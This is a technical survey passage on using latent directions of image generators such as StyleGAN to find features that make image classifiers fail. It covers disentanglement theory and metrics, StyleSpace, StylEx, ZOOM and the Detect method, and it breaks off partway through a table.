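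The oldest way to name a direction is to look at how it changes images. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with a slider for each direction and a box for typing its name, and Shen and Zhou built a similar one. People can choose the wrong name if they look at too few images or too little of the range. Chen and colleagues labelled one of their autoencoder's traversals of celebrity faces "Glasses (shared with Mustache)", apparently because the two features lie at opposite ends of one coordinate. Someone who moved the slider only one way would have called it glasses. A name can also fit some seed images but not others. The GANSpace direction for wrinkles ages an adult's face but barely changes a child's. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, a direction that makes the picture bluer looks like winter for some objects and night for others.

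To name a direction, the tester can score many images with an attribute classifier before and after the edit, then choose the feature whose score changes most. This covers thousands of images and gives the same answer every time, but it can only choose from the features the classifier scores. Checking the score for only one feature can also produce a misleading name. When Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on PGGAN, the SeFa directions listed under "gender" and "glasses" had identical scores. Both raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by 0.09, so they were evidently the same direction, and "gender" was the better name. InterFaceGAN, which is supervised, reduced this problem but did not remove it. Its glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 and the score for looking male by 0.37.

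The attribute classifier may have learned false cues too. If it relies partly on the age of the face to detect glasses, it will report glasses when a direction only adds wrinkles. The risk is greatest when the attribute classifier and the system under test were trained on the same photographs, since both may then rely on the same false cue. If they do, the naming step will hide the mistake the tester hopes to find.

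The exemplar score can lead to a channel being mislabelled if the examples share a second feature. Suppose all four grey-haired people in the invented case also wore glasses, and channel B, which controls glasses, took the values 18, 20, 18 and 20. Its δ would be 4, 5, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, giving θ = 9. Channel B would then outrank channel A and be mistaken for the grey-hair channel. Choosing examples that have only the target feature in common prevents this error, and looking at the edited images would reveal it.

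A vision-language model can name directions that no attribute classifier covers. The tester gives it the images from before and after an edit and asks what changed. Its vocabulary is open, so it can describe a higher collar even if nobody thought of collars beforehand. But it may mention only the most noticeable change and omit a smaller one, such as a slight shift of the eyebrows, that caused the system under test to change its output. A leading question, such as whether the hair became greyer, is more likely than an open question to produce a report of a change that didn't happen. A tester can estimate how often the model reports nonexistent changes by including pairs of identical images and counting how often it describes a difference.

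## Checking that a latent direction changes only one feature

Suppose a tester has found a direction for stroke thickness in a digit generator. One step along it thickens the stroke by 1 unit but also increases the slant by 0.3 units. The classifier under test hardly reacts to thickness, losing 0.2 from its logit for the correct digit per unit. It reacts strongly to slant, losing 2 per unit. One step therefore lowers the logit by

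0.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8.

Slant accounts for 0.6 of this drop, or 75%. A tester who attributes the whole drop to thickness overstates the classifier's sensitivity to thickness by a factor of four. Anyone who follows the tester's report will then collect digits of varied thickness instead of the digits of varied slant that the classifier needs.

How much off-target change a tester can accept depends on the system under test. To keep slant's share of the drop below 10% here, one step can change slant by at most 0.011 units, which is too little to notice by eye. If the classifier were equally sensitive to both features, 0.11 units would be acceptable. Off-target change can also hide a weakness. If thickness lowered the logit by 0.6 per unit and slant raised it by 2 per unit, one step would leave the logit unchanged, and the tester would wrongly conclude that thickness has no effect. Detect classified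 some style channels as both relevant and spurious, which can happen when one channel changes two features.

### Why images alone don't determine the directions

Even a well-trained generator may have directions that each change several features, so a check is needed. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that training on unlabelled images can't guarantee one feature per direction without further assumptions. The two-feature example from the discussion of β-VAE, in which a 45-degree rotation mixes thickness with slant, shows why.

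Let z₁ be thickness and z₂ slant, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Define two new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For these Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). Suppose one decoder generates images of digits from z, and a second takes u, rotates it back to z and passes it to the first. The two decoders produce every image with the same probability, but a step of 1 along z₁ changes only thickness, while a step of 1 along u₁ changes thickness and slant by 0.71 each. No set of images can be evidence for one decoder over the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

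The theorem extends this to any latent space with more than one coordinate, provided the coordinates are independent. Infinitely many one-to-one maps f leave the distribution of codes unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). For codes spread evenly over a square, one such map converts each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotates the result, and converts back. The conversion is needed because rotation alone would turn the square into a diamond.

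Real training methods make further assumptions, called inductive biases, that favor some solutions over others. These biases come from the network's design, the training procedure or the data. One example is the axis-aligned clouds that a variational autoencoder's encoder produces. Locatello and colleagues accept that such biases might be enough in practice, so they also ran experiments.

Researchers trained more than 12,000 autoencoders on seven simple datasets with known features. On each dataset, they used six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which often led a run with a poor setting to score higher than a run with a good one.

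Locatello and colleagues then looked for ways to identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the estimated total correlation showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing the best setting on a labelled dataset and reusing it elsewhere. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score differed as well. A tester choosing among several autoencoders therefore needs some labels or a direct measurement of the features.

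A low total correlation can also mislead a tester who starts from a real image. The total correlation penalty applies to codes sampled from the encoder's distribution for each image, but people normally encode an image as the mean of that distribution. As the penalty grew, the sampled codes became less correlated, but for most methods the means became more correlated.

### Assumptions that get round the theorem

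Later work has looked for assumptions under which unlabelled images are enough. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define a feature by its effect on the image instead of by statistical independence. Let f be the function that turns feature values into an image, so that ∂f/∂zᵢ lists how much each pixel changes when feature i changes slightly. They require these lists to be at right angles for every two features:

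(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

The proof also requires that every combination of feature values can occur, and it places a technical condition on how the directions turn from point to point. Under all these conditions, the images determine the features up to their order and the scale of each, even if the features are correlated.

The requirement about combinations rules out rotated axes. If thickness and slant each range from −1 to 1, their combinations fill a square. In the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂, the square becomes a diamond, so u₂ must be zero when u₁ is at its maximum. Some combinations of u₁ and u₂ never occur, so these coordinates can't be the features. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the version of the proof for independent features allows at most one Gaussian feature.

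Simon and colleagues tested the idea with 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the right-angle constraint fitted the data but failed to recover the factors. Adding the constraint made recovery much better, often almost perfect, and it worked about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

They also removed the corresponding preference from a β-VAE by replacing the encoder's axis-aligned clouds with flexible ones. The average disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D (computer-drawn scenes of a single object in a room) and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. This supports Burgess and colleagues' hypothesis that the shape of the clouds helps training find useful axes, so a penalty on dependence alone can't explain the success of these autoencoders.

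Photographs and handwriting probably don't meet the conditions. Thickness and slant both change the pixels along the edge of a stroke, so there is no reason to expect their effects to be at right angles. The same is true of eyeglasses and eye shape. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers a hierarchy of other conditions on how features act, some of which cover generators that cannot be inverted, but its guarantees are for groups of coordinates. The newer theorems give conditions under which labels are unnecessary, which the 2019 result left open. But to find out whether a face generator meets those conditions, a tester would have to know how the true features affect the pixels, and that takes labels or measurements.

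### Features that occur together

Most of the datasets in these experiments contain every combination of features equally often, but photographs don't. Older people wear glasses more often, and tall people have longer feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that draws its latent coordinates independently can match such correlated data exactly only if it is entangled. A perfectly disentangled model would generate short people with long feet more often than they appear in the training images, so it would fit the data worse than a model that mixes the two features. Karras and colleagues make a similar argument about men with long hair in StyleGAN's Z space.

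To see how much this matters, they trained autoencoders on datasets in which they deliberately correlated one pair of features. On Shapes3D, the pair was object size and viewing angle. Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two features in the latent code, so lower is better.

| Correlation between size and angle | Entanglement of size and angle | Median for the other pairs |
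|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When size and angle were strongly correlated in the training data, one coordinate typically changed them together in the same way, and another changed them in the opposite combination. The effect was much smaller on the other datasets. The most strongly correlated pair in dSprites scored 0.17, against 0.13 for the other pairs, and for images of a robot arm the scores were 0.20 and 0.16. Disentanglement scores computed over all the features did not reveal the problem. A tester interested in glasses should therefore check glasses and age specifically, even if the overall score is good.

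Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression that turned the two mixed coordinates into estimates of size and angle. This cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Linear regression doesn't suit features without a natural order, such as colour. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single feature, without labels for which one, worked better and often gave perfect disentanglement scores despite the correlation. Neighbouring video frames can sometimes supply such pairs.

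The entangled models could also reconstruct combinations absent from the training data, such as a large object at a small angle. This is encouraging for testing, because varying a single feature often produces combinations that were rare or absent in the generator's training data.

### Scores for a whole latent space

Nearly all disentanglement scores require the true value of every feature. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the earlier experiments to more than 14,000 models and compared seven scores. One is the disentanglement score that Wu and colleagues used for StyleGAN2. The other six work as follows.

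| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| β-VAE score | Hold one feature fixed, vary the rest, and train a linear classifier to identify the fixed feature from differences between codes |
| FactorVAE score (the one quoted earlier for Kim and Mnih) | Hold one feature fixed, find the coordinate that varies least, and use it to identify the fixed feature |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | For each feature, subtract the information in the second-best coordinate from the information in the best, and divide by the feature's entropy |
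| SAP | For each feature, compare how well the two best coordinates predict it |
| Modularity | For each coordinate, check how little information it carries about any feature other than its main one |
| Interventional robustness | Change the other features and record how far the coordinates move |

Wu and colleagues used a set of three scores, known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute them, a tester trains a predictor for each feature from the latent code, then records how heavily it relies on each coordinate. Let R_kj be the importance of coordinate j for predicting feature k, with K features in all. Dividing each coordinate's importances by their sum gives shares P_kj that add up to 1. The disentanglement of coordinate j is

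D_j = 1 + Σₖ P_kj log_K P_kj,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. It equals 1 if the coordinate matters for only one feature and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score averages the D_j, giving more weight to coordinates with more total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each feature's importances across the coordinates. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

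Disentanglement scores are easy to misread because they depend on the number of features, K. Suppose a coordinate's importance is 90% for thickness and 10% for slant. With only two features, its disentanglement score, D, is 0.53. If there are 31 features and the other 29 have no importance, the same split scores 0.91. Raising K to the power 1 − D gives the number of equally important features that would produce the same score, which is easier to interpret. It is about 1.4 in both cases.

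Different scores can also rank the same models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D whose latent traversals look about equally clean. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other has 0.33 and 0.94. The scores also conflict in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), where an ordinary variational autoencoder scores 0.67 for DCI disentanglement on the same dataset but only 0.035 for MIG. One reason is that MIG is closer to a completeness score. If two coordinates both control thickness and nothing else, thickness adds almost nothing to the MIG, but DCI disentanglement is perfect. A tester trying to explain a failure already found would care more about the DCI score.

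Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on codes they had built with an exactly known relation to the features. Every common score failed in at least one ordinary setting. When the number of coordinates in an entangled code increased from 1.5 to 10 times the number of features, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the code was just as entangled. A code that preserves all the information can also get a low DCI disentanglement score if the predictor spreads importance across correlated coordinates. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code with the same number of coordinates, to see how high a meaningless code would score.

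A tester without labels can instead examine the output. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* reduces its table of each latent coordinate's effects to a single index of how separate those effects are. Because retrained models number their coordinates differently, the framework matches coordinates across several training runs before averaging. For images, the index measures changes in pixels, so it can't distinguish a coordinate that changes one feature of the eyes from one that changes two features in the same place.

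### What the StyleSpace study measured

StyleGAN2's training photographs come without known feature values, so Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces from random codes and ran 40 classifiers on each, covering attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. They kept the 31 attributes for which more than 5% of the faces were positive and more than 5% were negative. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces with the most positive scores and the 2% with the most negative, half for training the predictors and half for testing them.

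A separate comparison with W+ used codes built from a different random w for each layer. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use.

| Attributes | Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 31 | W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 31 | S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
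| 25 | W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 25 | S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

A channel equally important for 31^0.25 ≈ 2.4 of the 31 attributes would have a disentanglement score of 0.75, the score for S. The corresponding numbers of attributes are about 4.9 for W and 10.7 for Z. S is clearly the best of the three, but 2.4 is well above the ideal of one attribute per channel. Some of the gap may come from overlap between the attributes, since a channel that lengthens a fringe can affect both "bangs" and "receding hairline".

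The number of dimensions doesn't fully explain Joshi and colleagues' results. W scored higher than Z with the same number of dimensions, and S scored higher than W+ with slightly fewer. But S has almost 18 times as many dimensions as W, which may account for part of its higher score. S leads W by 0.21 and W+ by 0.09, and the different images and attributes make it impossible to say how much of the larger gap comes from dimensions. A random-number baseline would have helped, but the comparison doesn't include one.

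A more basic limitation is that DCI measures which features a channel predicts, whereas a tester needs to know which features it changes. The network computes all 9,088 style channels from the same 512 values of w, so the channels are far from independent. A channel that has no effect on glasses may still predict them well if it correlates with one that adds them.

Using only the clearest examples also makes the results look cleaner than they would on ordinary faces. For each attribute, the scores leave out 96% of the faces, including all those with slightly grey hair or half a smile. InterFaceGAN's boundaries in PGGAN, for example, were less accurate on faces between the extremes. A tester who gradually moves a face towards the point where the classifier fails will produce many faces in that middle range.

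The attribute classifiers can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man and their grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman, evidently because both had learned correlations with gender from their training photographs. If the generator learned the same correlations, the classifier may label a mixture of lipstick and femininity as lipstick, and a channel that changes both will appear to control only lipstick.

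### Single channels and localised channels

Wu and colleagues found that single channels controlled 16 of 26 facial attributes. They had started with 40 attributes and removed nine that the generated faces rarely showed, two that were too subjective and three that describe a middle or usual state, such as "no beard". They count earrings among the 16, although they note that the earring channel is entangled with gender. They also list arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows among the ten failures, but their search for localised channels found one for each. Leaving out earrings and adding the two eyebrow attributes gives 17 of 26.

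The remaining failures mostly involve features that are correlated in the training photographs. High cheekbones are correlated with smiling, big lips with skin colour, and bags under the eyes with eye size. "Young" has no single channel, but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own. These three channels are more useful than a single age control would be, because a tester who finds that a classifier fails on older faces can use them to identify which sign of age is responsible.

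Locally active channels, whose effects fall mainly in one region of the image, made up 30.9% of the shape-changing channels for faces, 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. The method may therefore be much less useful for testing models on street scenes or interiors than the face results suggest. A localised channel also isn't necessarily disentangled, because one that acts only on the hair can change both its colour and its length.

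Wu and colleagues judged for themselves which localised face channels were meaningful, and they describe their counts as subjective. Their counts over nine regions add up to 37 meaningful channels among the 45 most localised (the top five in each region), or 82%. The proportion falls to 69% for the top ten in each region and 57% for the top twenty. They had looked for channels that act on a given region or attribute. Knowing what they hoped to find makes it easier to see meaning in a vague change, so independent judges might have given lower counts.

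### Measuring what an edit changes

To compare edits directly, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency. The measure records how much an edit aimed at one attribute changes the others. For a target attribute t, such as grey hair:

1. Choose faces with little or only mild greying.
2. Move each face along the direction until the grey-hair logit has changed by a set amount, from a quarter of a standard deviation to one standard deviation. The standard deviation is that of the logit over the 500,000 generated faces.
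3. Record the change Δlᵢ in the logit of every other attribute i, and divide it by that attribute's own standard deviation σᵢ.
4. Average over the other attributes for the mean version, or take the largest for the maximum version, and then average over the faces.

With k other attributes, the mean version is

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σᵢ].

The published formula omits the absolute-value bars, but without them an increase in one attribute would cancel a decrease in another.

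Step 2 makes methods comparable by requiring each to produce the same amount of target change. Wu and colleagues compared single style channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN directions on the same 3,000 faces, for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The style channels changed other attributes less at every step size, on both the mean and the maximum version of the measure. They also changed the person's identity less, as measured by the face-recognition network FaceNet. In the example images, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction added wrinkles, and GANSpace's lipstick direction changed the lightness of the face.

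This is better evidence for a tester than the DCI scores, because it comes from actual edits. However, it covers only three attributes, each of which has a good single channel. The comparison also leaves out faces for which the search failed to reach the required change, and a direction may behave worst on those faces.

Averaging the changes in the other attributes can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose an edit changes one of 30 other attributes by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves the rest alone. The mean change is then 0.05 standard deviations. The maximum is 1.5, but it doesn't show which attribute changed, so a tester can't check whether the system under test is sensitive to that attribute. Neither the mean nor the maximum can detect a change in a feature that has no classifier, such as the direction of the light.

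### A checking procedure

A tester can combine these methods into a check on each direction before blaming a feature for a failure.

1. Use the step size from the test itself. If the classifier failed after a move of two standard deviations, measure off-target change at two standard deviations. A direction that is clean for small steps may not stay clean, as when making a face older in W also added glasses. Steps that are too large create a different problem. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, show that if a coordinate's values typically spread over only 0.1, sweeping it from −3 to 3 exaggerates its effect about tenfold compared with a sweep scaled to that spread, assuming the decoder is roughly linear.

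2. Apply the edit to many seed images. They should include the ones on which the system under test failed and cover the kinds of image the report will mention. If no off-target change appears in 300 randomly chosen seeds, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in no more than about 1% of such images. With 30 seeds, the limit is about 10%.

3. Measure every feature for which a measurement exists. For digits this means thickness, slant and width, and for faces it means running all the available attribute classifiers, preferably ones trained on different photographs from the system under test. Wu and colleagues also ran their classifiers on copies of each face with the same style code but new random noise. The logits changed slightly even there, so an off-target change counts only if it exceeds that background.

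4. Ask people who don't know the intended feature. Show them each original and edited image in random order and let them describe every difference they see, before asking about particular features. As when checking a vision-language model, mix in pairs without any edit, and add pairs edited along other directions. At least two people should judge each pair, and the report should give their rate of agreement. A vision-language model can handle more images, but only after the tester has compared its answers with those of people.

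5. Check that the intended feature changed as well. A direction that does nothing has no side effects. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequential data, scores models on both counts, the change in the target and the preservation of everything else.

6. Publish the whole table of directions against attributes, with the average change and its spread for each entry. Readers can then look up the feature they suspect instead of relying on an average.

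When the table reveals an off-target change, the tester can often correct for it. In the example from the start of the section, the table might contain these rows:

| Direction | Change in thickness | Change in slant | Measured drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thickness" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "slant" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The slant direction changes only slant, so the logit falls by 2.0 per unit of slant. A step along the thickness direction also adds 0.3 units of slant, which accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 drop in the logit and leaves 0.2 for thickness. The tester can confirm this by making a third image, one step along the thickness direction and 0.3 steps back along the slant direction. Its logit should be only 0.2 lower than the original image's.

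With more features, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations. It works only if each feature's effect is proportional to the size of its change and the effects add together, which the third image helps to test. The equations must also include every feature that matters. If the thickness direction also shortened the top bar of the seven and nobody had measured the bar, the calculated effect of thickness would include the effect of the shorter bar.

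## Searching for the features that change the model's output

After checking a generator's directions, a tester knows which features the generator can vary, but not which of them affect the system under test. The obvious way to find out is to move one style channel at a time, generate the new image and see how the classifier's output changes. Moving each of 9,088 channels in both directions for 100 seed images requires generating about 1.8 million images.

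With gradients, the search takes much less computation. The gradient of a classifier's score with respect to the style channels gives the rate at which the score changes when each channel moves slightly. One backward pass through the classifier and the generator computes it for all channels at once. This requires white-box access, meaning the tester has the classifier's weights and can compute derivatives. A tester with black-box access can only submit images and read the outputs.

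### Averaging gradients over many images

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, rank style channels by their average gradient. If G(s) is the image generated from style parameters s, and C_t is the classifier's score for the true class t, channel j is ranked by

gⱼ = average of ∂C_t(G(s)) / ∂sⱼ.

The average covers either all the generated images or only those of one class. The experiment used MNIST, with half of the digits made blurred and noisy. The tested model was a small convolutional network with 97% accuracy.

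To show what a highly ranked channel does, the method starts from the average style code for a digit and moves only that channel, in the direction that lowers the true class's score, until the score falls to 0.50. For one starting digit, three of the top ten channels added noise, as ordinary image filters can. Another three deformed the digit's shape, which those filters can't do, three hid part of the digit, and one made it fainter.

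A gradient only describes the effect of a small change, so a channel with a steep gradient may have little effect when changed by a larger amount. When looking for changes of class, Le Coz and colleagues skipped some highly ranked channels because changing them did not affect the classification. Averaging effects across images can also hide an important channel, because opposite effects on different images cancel out, as they can in the causal concept effect. Averaging absolute values would keep such a channel near the top of the ranking, but the tester would have to find the harmful direction separately for each image.

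The procedure also doesn't check whether the altered image still shows the original digit. For the digit 4, the most influential channels added noise or distorted the strokes. For the digit 3, they turned the image into an 8, a 1 or a 5, which a classifier is right not to label "3". Le Coz and colleagues call all of these corner cases. Even when the digit is still a 3, a score of 0.50 doesn't amount to an error, because the other nine classes share the remaining half and the true class normally still has the highest score.

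The ranking is more convincing as a way to compare classifiers. Accuracy on generated digits fell steadily with distance from the centre of the correctly classified ones when that distance was computed from about 100 influential channels. It fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits. The steady decline disappeared when distance was computed from most or all of the channels. The digits 3 and 9 were also harder to classify than 0 and 7.

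Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, then involved the classifier in the generator's training. They gave StyleGAN2 an extra input, the confidence the classifier should have in the image. After training, a tester can hold the random input fixed, lower the requested confidence and watch the image change. On MNIST with noise and blur, lowering it made the digits noisier, blurrier and less well formed. Because these features all change together, the method can't attribute the lost confidence to any one of them. In addition, the classifier's actual confidence often differed from the requested value.

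### Training the generator with the classifier

An ordinary StyleGAN can learn to produce realistic images while leaving out small details that a classifier depends on. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) saw this with photographs of the retina. The classifier under test detected diabetic macular edema, a swelling that damages sight. When they trained StyleGAN2 without the classifier, the classifier labeled every generated retina "healthy". No style channel could add signs of disease, so a tester searching those channels would have found nothing that affected the classifier.

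Their method, StylEx, puts the classifier into the training. An encoder converts each training image x into a code w. The generator receives w together with the classifier's output C(x), and tries to reproduce the image as x′. The training objective includes the usual GAN terms, a penalty for differences between x and x′, and a classifier loss:

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)).

If the classifier gives the original retina a 90% chance of disease and the reconstruction only 10%, the loss is about 1.76. It falls to zero if the two outputs agree. The generator therefore has to reproduce the details that the classifier uses, even if they cover only a few pixels.

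After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for channels that push images towards a chosen class:

1. Collect images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. For every image, move each style channel up and then down, and record the change in the chosen class's logit.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard a channel if moving it either way raises the average logit, because its effect has no consistent direction.
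4. Keep the channel and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images for which that one change raised the logit by more than a set threshold, and repeat from step 3 with the rest.

Removing images in step 5 prevents the procedure from selecting several channels that work on the same images. Here is an invented case with four images and a threshold of 1:

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
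|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A plain ranking would choose A and then B, leaving images 3 and 4 unexplained. AttFind chooses A, removes images 1 and 2, and then chooses C, which averages 2.0 on the remaining images.

To explain a particular image, a tester can try the selected channels separately and keep those with the largest effects. If no single change is enough, the tester can add changes one at a time, always choosing the one that moves the output most, until the classification flips. In one example, a leaf's classification flipped only after three changes, each with a small effect by itself, so it would have been wrong to attribute the flip to any one of them.

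Lang and colleagues measured the value of each part of StylEx by changing up to ten channels in each of 1,000 images and counting how often the classification flipped. They compared StylEx with AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and with channels chosen by Wu and colleagues' method, which uses labels instead of the classifier's response to edits.

| Classifier | AttFind, StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Channels chosen from labels |
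|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

For faces, almost all of the improvement came from searching with the classifier's outputs. Training the generator with the classifier added less than one percentage point, so a tester can use a downloaded generator. For leaves, wild cats and especially retinas, the tester has to train the generator with the classifier. Cats and dogs look so different that ten changes were rarely enough to flip the classifier's output, but 40 changes flipped it for 94% of the images.

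StylEx doesn't check the classifier's output against the correct label either. Lang and colleagues designed it to explain what a classifier has learned, whether right or wrong, so a tester has to add an oracle to identify failures.

Giving the generator the classifier's output could also produce a channel that changes several features typical of a class together, because every style parameter is a linear function of that output and w. In a user study, people could usually tell the top channels apart, which suggests that this problem wasn't widespread. Every new classifier also needs its own generator, which makes it hard to compare two classifiers on the same channels.

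### Searching over features named in words

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this retraining by starting from a list of features that the tester writes. Its system, ZOOM, uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. To get a direction for eyeglasses, ZOOM subtracts CLIP's code for "a face" from its code for "a face with Eyeglasses". A matrix converts the difference into changes to the style channels. To build the matrix, a program changes one channel at a time and records how CLIP's code for the image changes. ZOOM drops the smallest entries from the converted difference, and the rest form the direction dᵢ for feature i.

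The edited image is

x̂ = G(s + Σ wᵢ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖),

where wᵢ sets how far the image moves along each direction. ZOOM adjusts these weights by gradient descent to minimise the sum of three weighted losses. One pushes the classifier towards the opposite answer, another preserves the overall structure of the image, and the third penalises any change in CLIP's judgement of the property under test. When the system under test detects eyeglasses, for instance, this last loss discourages edits that simply add or remove glasses. The tester needs gradients through the classifier, but not a labelled test set.

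For a report on individual features, ZOOM optimises one weight at a time. The sensitivity to feature i is the average change in the classifier's probability:

hᵢ = E |f(x) − f(x̂ᵢ)|.

The cat-and-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils. An eyeglasses classifier was especially sensitive to bushy eyebrows. The sensitivity score doesn't distinguish reasonable cues, such as vertical pupils for a cat, from features that aren't evidence of the label, such as bushy eyebrows for glasses.

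Luo and colleagues checked the scores by planting a bias. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 images of young people with bangs and 10,000 of older people without, plus only 100 images each of young people without bangs and older people with them. ZOOM gave bangs the highest sensitivity. It also found a planted dependence on lipstick. These are strong tests of whether the search can find a known dependence, although the planted biases were much more extreme than most biases in real data.

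Luo and colleagues repeated the bangs test with AttGAN, a generator trained on 15 labelled facial attributes. Bangs again scored highest, but the other features scored much lower. The researchers suggest that AttGAN separates features better because it learned from labels. If so, some of the sensitivity ZOOM measured for other features came from edits that also changed the bangs, and the shorter bars in its histogram are weak evidence that the model relies on those features.

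Luo and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed features other than its target. For 1,000 images, they optimised one feature at a time and recorded the change in CLIP's score for every feature on the list. The result is a matrix with a column for each edited feature and a row for each measured one. The largest values lie mostly on the diagonal, where the edited and measured features are the same. This is a better check than a general disentanglement score because it uses the same edits as the sensitivity test. But they also used CLIP to find the edit directions and to help preserve the label. If CLIP confuses lipstick with femininity, an edit may change both while the matrix shows only a change in lipstick. They acknowledge that they assume CLIP is unbiased.

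Allowing several features to change together makes failures easier to find but harder to explain. With five features, ZOOM flipped the age classifier on 62% of images. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91%. A tester would then have to undo the changes one at a time to learn which ones were necessary for the failure. *Vision Model Diagnosis* (Luo, 2023) also describes ZOOM's predecessor, which searched a fixed list of labelled features and altered individual pixels at the same time. The pixel changes made its attacks more effective, but failures could no longer be attributed to the labelled features alone.

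Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, put no limit on which features can change. They move the whole latent code along the gradient until the classifier reaches a target output, then use attribute predictors to measure what changed. In one example, the classifier had labelled a handwritten 6 as "0", and its output moved towards the correct answer as the stroke at the digit's top left grew longer. The method starts from an actual failure and needs no list of features in advance. But if smiling, lighting and age all change together, the attribute scores describe the new image without identifying which change mattered. Searching a list of single channels or named features makes the relevant feature easier to identify, provided it is on the list.

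### How Detect searches

Detect combines gradient screening with a test of each channel and a check on the label. Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Generate a seed image and record the classifier's logit for the target class.
2. Estimate how sensitive the logit is to each style channel. In each coarse or middle layer, keep the 15 most sensitive channels, and in each of the finest layers keep five.
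3. Move each kept channel by 10 units in the direction that should reduce the classifier's confidence. Call the channel influential if the logit falls by more than 40% of its original size.
4. Show a vision-language model the original image, the edited image and a mask of the differences. Ask whether the property that defines the label has changed, and take a majority vote over several images for each channel.
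5. Treat the channel as relevant if the property changed and as spurious if it didn't.
6. For relevant channels, use hill climbing to find the smallest move that changes the predicted class. Hill climbing tries small adjustments and keeps the ones that improve the result. The vision-language model then labels the new image.

For step 2, they compared three ways of estimating sensitivity on 50 faces. The plain gradient needs one backward pass. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of ten slightly perturbed copies, because a single gradient can be erratic. The finite-difference method needs only black-box access but has to generate a new image for each of the 9,088 channels.

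| Screening method | Average fall in the logit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.506 | 5.5 seconds |
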